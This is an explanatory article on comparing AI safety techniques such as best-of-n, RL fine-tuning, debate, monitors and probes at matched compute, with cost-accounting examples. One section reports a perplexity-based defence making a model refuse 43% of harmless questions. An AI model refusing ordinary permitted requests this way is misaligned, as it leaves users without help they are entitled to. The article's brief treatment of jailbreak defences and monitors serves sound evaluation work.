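# Comparing AI safety techniques at equal compute

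## The techniques and how they spend computation

AI safety techniques are methods for making AI systems more reliable and less harmful, or for letting people check what the systems do. Many techniques for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, work by using additional computation, or compute. A developer may train a model further, run it several times on the same question, or add a second model that argues with the first or monitors it. One kind of detector adds less than a millionth to the compute needed for an answer, while another, run sixteen times, can raise it to twenty times the original amount. A compute-matched comparison tests techniques using the same amount of compute for each, by a stated measure.

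Comparisons should match compute because more compute usually improves results by itself. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) describes this problem with Self-Refine, a method in which a model answers a question, criticises its answer and then rewrites it. Three rounds take seven calls to the model, while a plain answer takes one. If the final version is better than the first draft, the improvement may come from the self-criticism or from the additional compute. Mirzaei's remedy is to use the same amount of compute for independent attempts at the question, keep the most common answer, and see which procedure scores higher.

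The benefit of extra compute depends so heavily on the task that no standard discount will correct a comparison made at unequal compute. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised the usual budget tenfold on expert-level mathematics and gained about 12 percentage points, averaged over six models. On medical conversations, they gained less than half a point from a budget hundreds of times the usual one.

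### What a token costs

A language model is a large mathematical function that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. It writes an answer by adding one predicted token after another. Its predictions depend on its parameters, which are usually billions of numbers. Training sets the parameters by running the model on examples, measuring the error and adjusting the parameters to reduce it. After training, the parameters stay fixed, so a developer uses compute once to train the model and then again each time it answers a question.

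Compute is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications. The standard estimate for a model with N parameters is about 2N FLOPs for each token it reads or writes, and about 6N for each token in training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, explains this estimate. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass, which turns input into a prediction, takes about 2N FLOPs. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how the error would change with each parameter. The backward pass takes about twice as many FLOPs as the forward pass because it needs two sets of derivatives, one for the parameters and one for the intermediate values inside the network.

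The European Commission (2025) uses the same formula in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models. In its example, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or about 7.5 × 10²², FLOPs.

In the estimate of 2N FLOPs per token, N should count only the parameters that the model uses for that token, which in some models is a fraction of the total. The estimate also leaves out the work of relating each token to all the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) puts this work at 2 × layers × text length × width FLOPs per token, where width is the number of values that the model carries for each token from layer to layer. For a model of standard proportions and a width of 4,096, this adds about 1% to the 2N on a text of 500 tokens, so the estimate is good for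 short questions. On a text of 50,000 tokens it doubles the total, so the estimate is too low for long transcripts.

### Techniques that aim at better answers

Best-of-n draws n answers from a model and keeps the one that a scorer rates highest. The scorer is usually a reward model, which developers train to stand in for human judgement, typically using records of which answers people preferred. Best-of-n doesn't change the original model, so it uses nearly all of its compute when answering questions, and it uses that compute again for each new question. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides this compute into generation and evaluation. The division matters because a count of samples covers only generation.

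Majority voting, also known as self-consistency, samples several independent answers and takes the most common one. It needs no scorer, but it only works with answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, so it is of little use for essays.

Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning uses its extra compute during training. It trains the model further so that its answers earn a higher reward. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a loop with three stages. The model generates answers to a batch of questions, a reward model or an automatic check assesses them, and a training step makes the well-rewarded answers more likely. The loop then repeats with the updated model.

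Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, estimate the compute for one turn of the loop as 2N for every sampled token plus 6N for every token in the update. This covers only the model being trained. The reward model also has to process every answer. In many set-ups, a reference model does too. This is a frozen copy of the original model, used to limit how far the new model drifts (usually measured by KL divergence). PPO, a widely used algorithm, adds a critic, which predicts the reward from an unfinished answer and also needs training.

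If all these models are the same size, we can measure compute in units of one forward pass over a question and its answer. Writing the answer takes 1 unit, the reward and reference models take 1 each, and the update takes 3, for a total of 6. A critic adds 1 for its prediction and 3 for its update, which brings the total to 10. After training, only the new model runs, and it uses the same compute to answer as the old one did.

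### Techniques that check answers or explain them

In judged debate, two models argue before a judge, who decides which answer or claim is right. Researchers hope that a judge who knows less than the debaters can still reach the right verdict, because each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes. In consultancy, a single model argues before the judge for an answer that may be wrong, with no opponent. Researchers use consultancy as a baseline to test whether adding an opponent improves the judge's verdicts.

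Both techniques use compute on every question, and the amount grows with the number of speeches because each new speech lengthens the transcript the next speaker must read. The judge is either another model, which uses additional compute, or a person, whose time can't be measured in FLOPs. Some developers also train the debaters to persuade, which uses compute once rather than on every question.

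In multi-agent discussion, several models exchange answers over rounds and settle on one, commonly by a vote. It resembles judged debate and is often called multi-agent debate, including in Mirzaei's paper. But its purpose is closer to that of majority voting, because there is no weaker judge to persuade.

A monitor scores a model's inputs, outputs or internal states for signs of harm or error. The monitor is often a second language model that reads the first one's output and returns a suspicion score, either immediately or after writing out its reasoning. A developer can run it once, or run it many times and average the scores. The relevant measure is marginal compute, the amount a technique adds to a system that would be running anyway.

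A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. The model computes these intermediate values anyway, so running the probe adds very little computation. Training the probe requires labelled examples and a forward pass of the model on each one, but no change to the model.

Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's output. The direct way is to remove some examples, retrain the model and measure the difference, which takes a whole training run each time. Other methods use less compute by comparing the direction in which a training example pushes the parameters (its gradient) with the direction that would make the output more likely. Collecting gradients for all the training data still takes a forward and a backward pass over all of it, about as much compute as another round of training on the same data. The results also vary with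 random factors in training, such as the order of the examples. Researchers can average out this variation over several separately trained models, but each model requires its own training run.

### A worked example

This example uses a model with 8 billion parameters, a 200-token question and a 300-token answer. Processing these 500 tokens at 16 billion FLOPs each takes 8 × 10¹² FLOPs, which serves as the unit of comparison. Every additional model is assumed to have 8 billion parameters, and every call to reread its whole input, which overstates the compute when software stores earlier results. Each debater or consultant makes three 150-token speeches. In the discussion, three models each write an answer, then revise it once after reading all three answers. The monitor writes 100 tokens of reasoning.

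| Technique | Cost paid once | Cost per question (plain answer = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | none | 1 |
| Majority voting, 8 answers | none | 8 |
| Best-of-8 | training the reward model | 16 |
| RL fine-tuning | training the reward model, then 4.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs for a million practice answers | 1 |
| Judged debate | none, unless the debaters need training | 11 |
| Consultancy | none, unless the consultant needs training | 4 |
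| Multi-agent discussion | none | 11 |
| Answer plus monitor, run once | none, unless the monitor needs training | 2.2 |
| Answer plus monitor, run 16 times | none, unless the monitor needs training | 20 |
| Answer plus probe | 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs for 10,000 labelled examples | 1.0000005 |
| Answer plus data attribution | 4.8 × 10²² FLOPs per model trained on a trillion tokens, and as much again for its gradients | 4, plus the comparison with the training data |

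Best-of-8 uses as much compute as sixteen plain answers because the reward model has to read everything the first model wrote. With a reward model of 1 billion parameters, it uses as much as nine. In the discussion, the models write only six answers in total, but rereading one another's answers nearly doubles the compute used. Techniques matched by number of answers would therefore still use quite different amounts of compute.

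The RL figure assumes no critic. It is about equal to the extra compute that best-of-8 uses, compared with plain answers, on 400,000 questions. A laboratory running a small experiment may never ask that many, but a popular chatbot would reach that number quickly, so best-of-8 may well take less compute for the laboratory and RL less for the chatbot.

### Why repetition helps and why the help fades

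Several of these techniques amount to repeating the same operation. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p, and its attempts are independent. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one is correct with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.2, this gives 20% with one attempt, 59% with four, 83% with eight and 97% with sixteen. The first attempt adds 20 percentage points and the eighth only 4, because an earlier attempt has usually succeeded by then.

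Real models improve more slowly than that because p varies from question to question. Hariri and colleagues sampled 80 answers to each competition mathematics question from each of 20 model configurations. For the median configuration, the share of questions with at least one correct answer rose from 56% with one attempt to 82% with 80. If every question had the same 56% chance of being answered correctly on each attempt, four attempts would have reached 96%. The gain was probably smaller because easy questions need no second attempt and some hard ones have a p so close to zero that even 80 attempts rarely produce a correct answer.

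The formula also gives only an upper limit on accuracy, because something still has to pick out the correct answer. Hariri and colleagues found that, for the configuration with the best single answers, at least one of the eighty answers was correct on 92% of questions, but majority voting chose correctly on only 78%. Voting converges on whichever answer the model gives most often. If a model gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. When the right answer is the most common one, a few votes are usually enough to find it. In one of Mirzaei's tests, with a small model on school arithmetic, going from one sample to about eight raised the accuracy of voting by 9 points, and going on to sixteen added less than 2.

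Monitors and data attribution methods often repeat a computation for another reason, to average out noise. Variance measures this noise. For an estimate that is right on average, it is the average squared error. If m such estimates are equally noisy and each pair has correlation r, the variance of their average is r + (1 − r)/m times the variance of one. Averaging sixteen independent estimates (r = 0) therefore cuts the variance to a sixteenth, but with r = 0.5 it falls only to 0.53 of the variance of one.

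One can think of each error as having a shared part, of size r, and a private part, of size 1 − r. Averaging shrinks the private part but not the shared part. If the same monitor reads a transcript sixteen times, anything it misunderstands about the transcript will affect all sixteen readings. At r = 0.5, four readings bring the variance down to 0.63 and twelve more bring it to 0.53, but it can never fall below 0.5. Four estimates with a correlation of 0.3 would bring it to 0.475, so a developer with spare compute may gain more by making the estimates less alike than by adding more of them.

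## What is counted as cost

The worked example measured every technique in FLOPs. Other studies count tokens, calls to a model, hours of processor time, money or human labels, and a technique that uses less than another by one measure can use more by a different measure. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) showed that parameter counts, FLOPs and running speed can rank the same models differently.

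### What each measure misses

FLOP counts are easy to compare across studies because they don't depend on the machine, but they leave out memory. *SOPO* (Dong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to mark hallucinations, meaning passages in an answer that the source documents don't support. When this student model made a mistake, a larger teacher model gave it a hint. The teacher has 80 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion of them for each token, so it takes fewer FLOPs per token than the student. Yet storing the teacher at two bytes per parameter takes 160 gigabytes, compared with 8 for the student. The teacher accounted for 14% of the training FLOPs but occupied 20% of the GPUs.

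Memory alone is a poor measure of compute because it doesn't show how long a model runs. Sampling eight answers one after another needs no more memory than sampling one, but takes eight times the FLOPs.

Many studies count generated tokens because they are easy to log, but this understates the compute used by a model that reads a lot and writes little. SOPO's teacher wrote about 170 tokens per hint, which averages to about 100 per training attempt because many attempts needed no hint. The FLOPs that Dong and colleagues count for the teacher correspond to about 1,800 tokens per attempt, presumably because it had to read the documents and the student's reasoning first.

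Counting all tokens, read and written, corrects this but can overstate the compute used for repeated text. About 40% of the input to SOPO's teacher was an unchanging opening, which the software could process once and reuse. A token count also gives a small model's tokens the same weight as a large model's. Counting calls is cruder still, because a call to the teacher, which returned about 170 tokens, counts the same as a call to the student, which returned about 1,500.

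GPU-hours are the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours they were in use. This includes time when a GPU sits idle while holding a model in memory, which a FLOP count excludes. But an hour on an old chip counts the same as an hour on a new one that does several times the work, so GPU-hours from different laboratories are hard to compare.

Delay, also called latency or wall-clock time, is how long a user or researcher waits for a result. It can understate how much compute a technique uses if the work can be spread over many machines. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) tested RandOpt, which makes thousands of randomly altered copies of a model, keeps the ones that score best and has them vote on each answer. One run finished in 3.2 minutes on 200 chips, equivalent to nearly 11 hours of work for one chip.

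Measuring cost in money combines all of this into one number, which is often what a buyer cares about. But providers set prices for commercial reasons and change them often. A price cut on one model can reverse the ranking of two techniques even though neither has changed. Providers also commonly charge several times as much for a token the model writes as for one it reads, so a technique that has a model read long transcripts may compare better with other techniques on price than on FLOPs.

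Human effort needs to be measured separately from compute. If it is measured by the number of labelled examples, a click on the better of two answers counts the same as an hour spent checking a report against its sources. Measuring hours avoids this problem, but an hour from a casual worker then counts the same as an hour from a specialist doctor, who may be much harder to hire.

### Different bills for one algorithm

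Two studies that both count FLOPs may still count different amounts of compute for the same algorithm. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common RL method, samples several answers to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Unlike PPO, it needs no critic.

The compute a study reports for GRPO, per parameter and per token, depends on which of four steps it counts. Generating the answer takes 2 FLOPs. Many systems then run the model over the finished answer to record each token's probability, which takes another 2. This helps because the generation and training software often calculate slightly different probabilities. Running a reference model, if there is one, takes 2 more, and the update takes 6, including 2 for its forward pass.

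Gan and Isola count 8 FLOPs in total, as does *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026). *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts 10.

| Source | Writing | Re-scoring | Reference model | Update | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan and Isola; Hoy and colleagues | 2, shared with the update | not counted | 2 | 4 | 8 |
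| Setlur and colleagues, for a close relative of GRPO | 2 | not counted | not counted | 6 | 8 |
| Liu and colleagues | 2 | 2 | none used | 6 | 10 |
| Dong and colleagues | 2 | not counted | not counted | 6, on 41.3% of answers | 4.5 |
| All four steps | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 12 |

The two totals of 8 have different components. Gan and Isola include a reference model but count only one forward pass for both generating the answer and updating the model. In practice, the update usually needs its own forward pass, because the software that generates answers doesn't keep the intermediate values that the backward pass requires. Setlur and colleagues count both forward passes but leave out the reference model. The figure of 4.5 is low because Dong and colleagues discarded more than half of GRPO's answers before the update, a common way to avoid training on questions from which the model would learn nothing.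 A reward model of the same size would add 2 to any of these totals.

Studies also differ in which tokens they multiply by these numbers. Liu and colleagues count only generated tokens, not the question. In SOPO, GRPO's answers averaged 2,700 tokens, but the published FLOPs correspond to about 3,660 tokens per answer, so the FLOPs figure probably includes the question and its documents.

These choices can change a result a lot. Hoy and colleagues compared GRPO with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the parameters and move the model towards the changes that score well. Each trial uses little compute because it has no backward pass, but the method needs many trials. By their formula, a short run of evolution strategies took 3.7 times as many FLOPs as GRPO, and a long run took 11 times as many. If GRPO uses 10 FLOPs per parameter per token instead of 8, the ratio for the short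 run falls to 3.0, and at 12 it falls to 2.5.

GRPO uses less compute than evolution strategies by any of these counts, but the choice of count affects how to interpret the accuracy scores. The long run of evolution strategies scored 1.5 to 5.2 percentage points higher than GRPO on all four tasks, with many times the compute. The short run scored higher than GRPO on three tasks and nearly 7 points lower on chemistry. Neither comparison shows which method would be more accurate at equal compute.

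Budgets described as equal may also differ when calculated from a study's own formulas. Gan and Isola aimed to give every method the same training FLOPs. Their formulas and published settings give 1.1 million units for PPO and 2.0 million for RandOpt, where a unit is one FLOP per parameter per token of answer length. GRPO comes to 1.6 million if the stated batch size of 1,024 refers to answers, and 13.1 million if it refers to questions. The match is therefore approximate at best, and it covers only training. RandOpt normally uses 50 models to answer each question, while the standard GRPO and PPO baselines use one.

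Gan and Isola point out this extra compute and show how to reduce it by training a single model on answers from the 50, which added about 2% to the training compute. On school arithmetic, the single model scored 84.3%, the vote 87.1% and the original model 79.8%. They also applied voting to the other methods, which raised PPO and GRPO to about 79% on a number puzzle and narrowed the gaps between methods.

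### Work done before the comparison starts

Liu and colleagues compared GRPO with on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes answers and a fixed teacher model scores every token. The teacher adds 2 FLOPs per token for each of its parameters. With a 1.7-billion-parameter student and a 32-billion-parameter teacher, each token takes 4.8 times as much compute as in GRPO. A comparison at equal training steps would leave out this extra compute. When Liu and colleagues matched FLOPs, GRPO generally did better than distillation from an outside teacher.

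Distillation looked much better when the teacher was a copy of the student that had already been trained with GRPO. Excluding the compute used to train the teacher, the student then reached the teacher's accuracy in mathematics with a fiftieth of the FLOPs that GRPO had needed. But, as Liu and colleagues note, someone who has the teacher already has the model they wanted. They also trained separate teachers for mathematics and code and combined them in one student. Including the teachers' training, this took 42% fewer FLOPs than reaching the same accuracy by running GRPO on both subjects together.

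Setlur and colleagues similarly had to decide whether to count the compute used to get their training data. Their method, PrefixRL, gives a model the beginning of a correct solution to a hard problem and trains it to finish the rest. To get the solutions, they sampled answers from the original model until one was correct. If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, each problem takes a thousand answers on average. Even with this sampling included, PrefixRL reached the same training accuracy as the best alternative with half the compute. Leaving the sampling out would be reasonable only for a developer who already had the solutions from earlier work.

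### How the unit changes the match

How two training runs compare depends on the unit used to measure them. Dong and colleagues compared their method SOPO with GRPO, training each for 632 steps. SOPO's full run took 18.9% more FLOPs than GRPO's, mainly because of the teacher, but only 10.6% more GPU-hours. It also finished 11.5% sooner, because it used 20 GPUs while GRPO used 16.

To match GRPO's budget, Dong and colleagues used earlier checkpoints of the SOPO model, from step 531 for equal FLOPs and step 571 for equal GPU-hours. They scored each checkpoint by F1, which combines the share of flagged text that is unsupported with the share of unsupported text that the model flags. The table shows SOPO's gain over GRPO in points out of 100, with 95% intervals, for marking the exact unsupported passages and for deciding whether an answer contains any hallucination.

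| What is equal | SOPO's last step | Gain in marking passages | Gain in judging whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 632 | 3.85 (1.33 to 6.57) | 1.61 (0.00 to 3.25) |
| GPU-hours | 571 | 3.25 (0.80 to 5.60) | 1.04 (−0.60 to 2.75) |
| FLOPs | 531 | 3.47 (0.93 to 6.00) | 0.69 (−1.07 to 2.44) |

SOPO's advantage in marking passages is nearly the same whichever unit is used for the comparison. Its advantage in judging whole answers shrinks by more than half at equal FLOPs, and the interval includes zero under either measure of compute. On HaluEval, a separate test of hallucination detection, the full SOPO run scored 0.46 points above CAPO, another RL method. The SOPO run that used the same FLOPs as GRPO scored 0.12 points below CAPO, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

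Matching by elapsed time would have had the opposite effect, giving SOPO more training than it received. At its average speed, SOPO could have completed about 714 steps in the time GRPO took to complete 632.

The match is approximate because it assumes every step uses the same amount of compute. If the student needed more hints early in training, the first 531 steps used more compute than average and the comparison slightly favours SOPO. Dong and colleagues trained each method only once, so the intervals reflect variation in testing but not in training. The version at step 531 scored slightly higher at marking passages than the one at step 571, so small differences between the rows mean little.

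Liu and colleagues argue for FLOPs because GPU-hours and delay also depend on the quality of a method's software and hardware. They had a language model read 406 recent papers on distillation and found three that prominently claimed a saving over GRPO. None of these savings was measured in FLOPs. Their argument is convincing for deciding which algorithm is better in principle. GPU-hours may be more useful to a laboratory deciding what to run on the GPUs it owns, because they include the time of the four GPUs needed to hold SOPO's teacher.

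### Spending limits and actual spending

Techniques given the same maximum number of tokens may use very different amounts, though researchers often call such comparisons equal. In the SOPO experiments, replies from both GRPO and SOPO could run to 8,192 tokens, but GRPO's averaged 2,700 tokens, 76% more than SOPO's 1,534. SOPO could also take up to six turns per attempt, but it averaged 1.57.

If no answer reaches the limit, the limit has no effect, so it can't have made the techniques use equal compute. To match actual use, researchers have to record how much compute each technique used and compare versions that used the same amount.

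A limit on answer length also distorts the comparison when only one technique reaches it. Liu and colleagues found that students distilled from outside teachers wrote longer and longer answers until they hit the maximum, which was 7,168 tokens for most of the training. The limit reduced the compute that distillation used, but may also have lowered its accuracy by cutting answers off. A higher limit might have increased both the compute and the accuracy of distillation, with little change for GRPO.

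When two sets of answers have different length limits, Liu and colleagues cut the longer answers to the shorter limit and grade them again. This gives exactly the text the model would have produced under the shorter limit, because each token depends only on the tokens before it. The method works only if the model isn't told the limit, since a model told it had less space might reach the answer sooner.

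### What runtime defences cost

Runtime defences are checks or extra instructions that a developer adds to a finished model to stop it from answering harmful requests. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested eleven of them in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*. They measured the tokens, delay and energy that the defences added on harmless questions, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

SmoothLLM, which runs the model several times on altered versions of a request, added the most overhead. On Llama 3.1 8B, it raised delay and energy use to more than five times their original levels. LlamaGuard, a second model that checks the answer, added mostly input tokens. A perplexity check, which blocks requests with statistically unusual wording, added very little overhead. Across the defences, delay and energy use rose in line with the number of tokens written.

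This extra computation made little difference in Zhang and colleagues' safety test. Llama complied with 7.5% of unsafe requests without a defence and 7.0% with either SmoothLLM or the perplexity check. The test is somewhat unfair to SmoothLLM, which is designed to resist deliberately manipulated requests rather than plain ones.

The perplexity check takes little compute, but with it Llama refused 43% of harmless questions from ordinary users, compared with 1.6% both without a defence and with SmoothLLM. SmoothLLM lowered Llama's accuracy on school arithmetic from 81% to 55%, while the perplexity check left it unchanged. A ranking by tokens or delay would include neither of these losses. It might even rank a defence higher for causing refusals, since a refusal is usually shorter than an answer.

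The choice of test questions also affects how slow a defence appears. Suppose a developer times two defences during simulated attacks and stops each test when the defence fails or after 20 requests. The weaker defence takes 3 seconds per request and fails on the second, so its test lasts 6 seconds. The stronger one takes 1 second per request and holds for all 20, so its test lasts 20 seconds. Comparing the total times makes the weaker defence look more than three times as fast, when it actually takes three times as long per request. Dividing each total by the number of requests removes this error. Timing the defences on harmless questions, as Zhang and colleagues did, also avoids it and is closer to what most users would experience.

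### Labelled examples and tuning

Two techniques given the same labelled examples may still use different amounts of compute. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Steering leaves the model's parameters unchanged and adds a fixed set of numbers to its activations to shift its behaviour in a chosen direction. A developer can derive those numbers from the same pairs by comparing the activations for the better and worse answers.

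Steering needs one forward pass over each answer, or 2 FLOPs per parameter per token. DPO needs 6 for the update and 2 for a reference model. A single round of DPO training therefore uses four times as much compute as steering on the same pairs, and more if it repeats the data, so steering could use at least four times as many pairs at equal compute. Comparing the methods on the same number of labels makes sense when experts must write them, but equal compute is a better basis when labels are plentiful.

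Dong and colleagues made one such comparison, giving SOPO and a simpler method the same 10,000 labelled examples. In the simpler method, the student was trained to imitate solutions the teacher had written in advance. SOPO scored 63.3 at marking passages and imitation scored 50.1. But SOPO sampled eight attempts per example in each of four rounds, while imitation used one solution per example in each round. If those solutions were about as long as GRPO's answers, imitation used roughly a seventh of SOPO's compute. More compute probably wouldn't have helped imitation much, though, because both methods started from a model that already scored 58.7, and imitation lowered that score.

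Few studies count the compute used for tuning, the trial runs that help researchers choose settings. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on worked solutions at four learning rates, which control how far each step moves the parameters. The model scored 18.9% on competition mathematics before this training. Afterwards, the four versions scored 14.8%, 29.0%, 53.4% and 0.8%, from the lowest learning rate to the highest. Anyone who had tried only one of the other three rates would have badly underestimated the method. Finding the best rate took four runs, so counting only the best run leaves out three quarters of the compute.

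Leaving out the compute used to search for good settings favours techniques with many settings. With four values to try for each setting, a full search takes four runs for one setting and sixteen for two. The omission also favours techniques whose runs use more compute. Hoy and colleagues searched for good settings for both GRPO and evolution strategies, but their compute ratio of 3.7 covers only one final run of each. If both methods had the same number of full-length trial runs, the search for evolution strategies would also have used 3.7 times as much compute. A developer who can reuse the settings on later models can spread the search compute over many runs, while one who trains a single model has to count all of it towards that model.

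## Equal budgets, equal results and full cost curves

After choosing a unit of compute, researchers still have to decide how to compare techniques. They can give every technique the same budget and compare results. They can set a target result and compare how much compute each technique needs to reach it. Or they can run each technique at many budgets and compare the curves of results against compute.

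An invented example shows how much this choice matters. A model answers 70% of questions correctly with one call. Majority voting raises this to 76% with three calls and 79% with nine. A multi-agent discussion, in which three copies of the model each write an answer and revise it twice, takes nine calls and scores 78%.

A paper could truthfully report that the discussion scores 8 points higher than a single answer, even though it scores one point lower than voting with nine calls. Voting also needs fewer calls to reach 78%, about seven if its accuracy rises smoothly between three calls and nine.

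These comparisons use the same number of model calls for each method. Six of the discussion's nine calls process all three answers again, so at equal FLOPs the discussion would have to be compared with a vote among about 20 answers, assuming questions and answers as long as in the earlier worked example.

### What each design can answer

Comparing techniques at a fixed budget suits someone who has a set amount of compute. METR (2026), which tests AI systems, considers this design sufficient when scores level off at a low budget. If scores are still rising, the result depends on the budget the tester chose.

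*More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimated the length of cybersecurity task that each model could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For one recent model, this length rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 4 hours with 50 million. Older models gained less, so the larger budget also widened the gap between models.

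Some budgets are too small or too large to show a difference between two techniques. No model that AISI tested could complete The Last Ones, a long simulated cyberattack, with less than 30 million tokens, so a pass-or-fail test at 10 million would have made all the models look equal. With a very large budget, two techniques may both solve every problem, and their final scores won't show whether one did so sooner.

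*COCO* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016), which describes a platform for comparing optimisation algorithms, argues for fixing the target quality instead and measuring the compute needed to reach it. On a graph of quality against compute, a fixed budget is a vertical line and a fixed target is a horizontal one. Only a fixed target supports statements such as "twice as fast". Halving an error has no such general meaning, because it may be easy on one problem and nearly impossible on another. The exchange rate between best-of-n and RL fine-tuning is a fixed-target measure, defined as the smallest n at which best-of-n matches one answer from the trained model.

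*Fixed-Target Runtime Analysis* (2020) explains that when a developer can switch methods partway through a run, fixed-budget results show which method to use for a given number of steps, while fixed-target results show which to use until quality reaches a given level.

A comparison at a fixed target fails when a technique never reaches the target. If voting levels off at 79%, no amount of compute will take it to 80%. For algorithms that reach the target only on some runs, Hansen and colleagues simulate restarting until one succeeds and add up the budget used by all the runs. An attempt that uses 1 unit and succeeds 20% of the time therefore needs 5 units per success on average, as does an attempt that uses 3 units and succeeds 60% of the time.

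Restarting works only if someone can tell whether an attempt succeeded. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends labelling a test "oracle-assisted" if retries happen only because the evaluator knows the first answer was wrong, since a real user would have to spend resources to find that out. When a monitor misses an attack, there is usually no sign that it failed, so restarting is rarely an option for monitoring.

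### The Pareto frontier

Testing across a range of budgets allows both kinds of comparison. One setting of a technique dominates another if it uses no more compute, gets a result at least as good, and is better on at least one of the two. The settings that no other setting dominates form the Pareto frontier. In the example, the single answer and both votes are on the frontier, but the discussion isn't, because voting scores higher with the same nine calls.

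*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) drew such frontiers for nine models on nine benchmarks. The models worked as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps with tools such as a web browser. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier, and the most expensive model was on it for only one benchmark. The frontier also depended on the unit, with Claude Opus 4.1 on it for three of eight benchmarks when the paper counted tokens but for only one when it counted dollars.

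A developer can also mix two settings. In the invented example, using three votes on half the questions and nine on the rest averages six calls per question and scores 77.5%. A new method that took six calls and scored 77% would be worse than this mixture, although neither setting alone dominates it. Kapoor and colleagues include such mixtures when they draw the frontier.

An experiment in *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) shows why a single comparison can mislead. It tested a rule that samples eight answers and accepts the most common one if at least three quarters agree, and otherwise takes a vote among 64 answers. On graduate-level science questions, a small model using this rule scored 36.8% with 40 samples on average.

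Always voting among 64 samples scored 36.9%, and the rule scored almost as well with 37% fewer samples. Always voting among 32 scored 36.2%, and the rule scored 0.6 points higher with 26% more samples. A mixture of the two votes that used the same average number of samples as the rule would score about 36.4%. The rule may therefore be a slight improvement on plain voting, but Bahuguna didn't test whether differences this small could be due to chance.

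Choosing a setting on the frontier requires another criterion. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that dividing accuracy by cost can favour a low-cost setting that isn't accurate enough to use. In the example, a single answer scores 70 points per call and nine votes score fewer than 9, so the ratio favours the single answer even if the task requires at least 75% accuracy. The alternative METR describes is to decide how much a better result is worth and subtract the cost. Going from three votes to nine adds 3 points and uses six more calls, so it is worthwhile only if a point is worth more than two calls.

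### The argument for matching compute

Suppose a paper reports that technique B beat technique A, and credits B's mechanism, such as the exchange of views in a discussion. The argument for matching compute has three premises and a conclusion:

1. B scored higher than A.
2. B used k times as much compute as A.
3. A would also score higher with k times as much compute.
4. Therefore, the result is evidence for B's mechanism only if B's lead is larger than A's gain from k times the compute.

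In the example, the discussion scored 8 points higher than the single answer but used nine times as many calls. Voting gained 9 points from the same increase in calls, so the discussion's lead is not evidence that exchanging views helped.

How much A gains depends on how it uses the extra compute. In the test by Hariri and colleagues where voting among 80 answers scored 78%, choosing the answer whose tokens had the highest average log probability scored only 66%, about 10 points below a single answer. Comparing B with A under that rule would make B look much better than it is, so a fair comparison should give A the best known way to use the budget.

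Even with a good rule, A may stop improving. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found that voting's gains in recent models level off early and sometimes turn into losses. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) gives a possible reason. It compared the same models with their reasoning mode on and off, and in all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to a question were more likely to be identical with reasoning on. Voting works best when wrong answers differ from each other, so this limits what extra samples can add.

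An average can also hide losses on many questions. Bahuguna found that a vote among 64 answers did worse than a single answer on 57% of questions for one small model and 66% for another, even though average accuracy rose by about 3 and 4 points. This can happen because a few large gains can outweigh many smaller losses. A large vote settles on the model's most common answer, so it can lose 20 points on a question the model gets right 20% of the time but gain 60 on one it gets right 40% of the time.

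If A's score has levelled off, B will keep most of its lead when both have the same budget. But researchers can only check this by running A at the larger budget. If A scores worse at that budget, they should use its best score at any budget up to the limit, because nobody has to use the whole budget.

High stakes are a good reason to compare techniques at a large compute budget, but they don't justify giving that budget only to B. METR points out that the last few points of reliability can be worth far more than the same number of points in the middle of the scale. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than a point but cuts failures to a tenth. A developer willing to use nine times as much compute on B to prevent a disaster would also use more on A.

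Small budgets can matter in high-stakes settings too. McFadyen and colleagues note that, for judging how dangerous a model could be, large budgets show what a well-funded group could do with it, while small ones show what people with few resources could do.

Another objection is that the extra compute may be nearly free. A laboratory may own GPUs that are idle at night, and in RL training some GPUs are often idle until others finish. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) found that a set-up with less idle time approached its highest accuracy with considerably less computing time.

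Idle hardware makes B cheaper to run, but A could usually use the same idle hours, so the argument still holds. An exception would be when one check can run overnight on saved transcripts and the other has to finish while a user waits. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises organisations to report token counts even if they pay for capacity rather than for each request, so that readers without spare capacity can work out their own costs.

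A matched comparison can also be unfair if its settings suit one budget and not another. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with pretraining. Each FLOP budget has its own best model size, because a model that is too small can't learn enough from its data and one that is too large gets through too little data.

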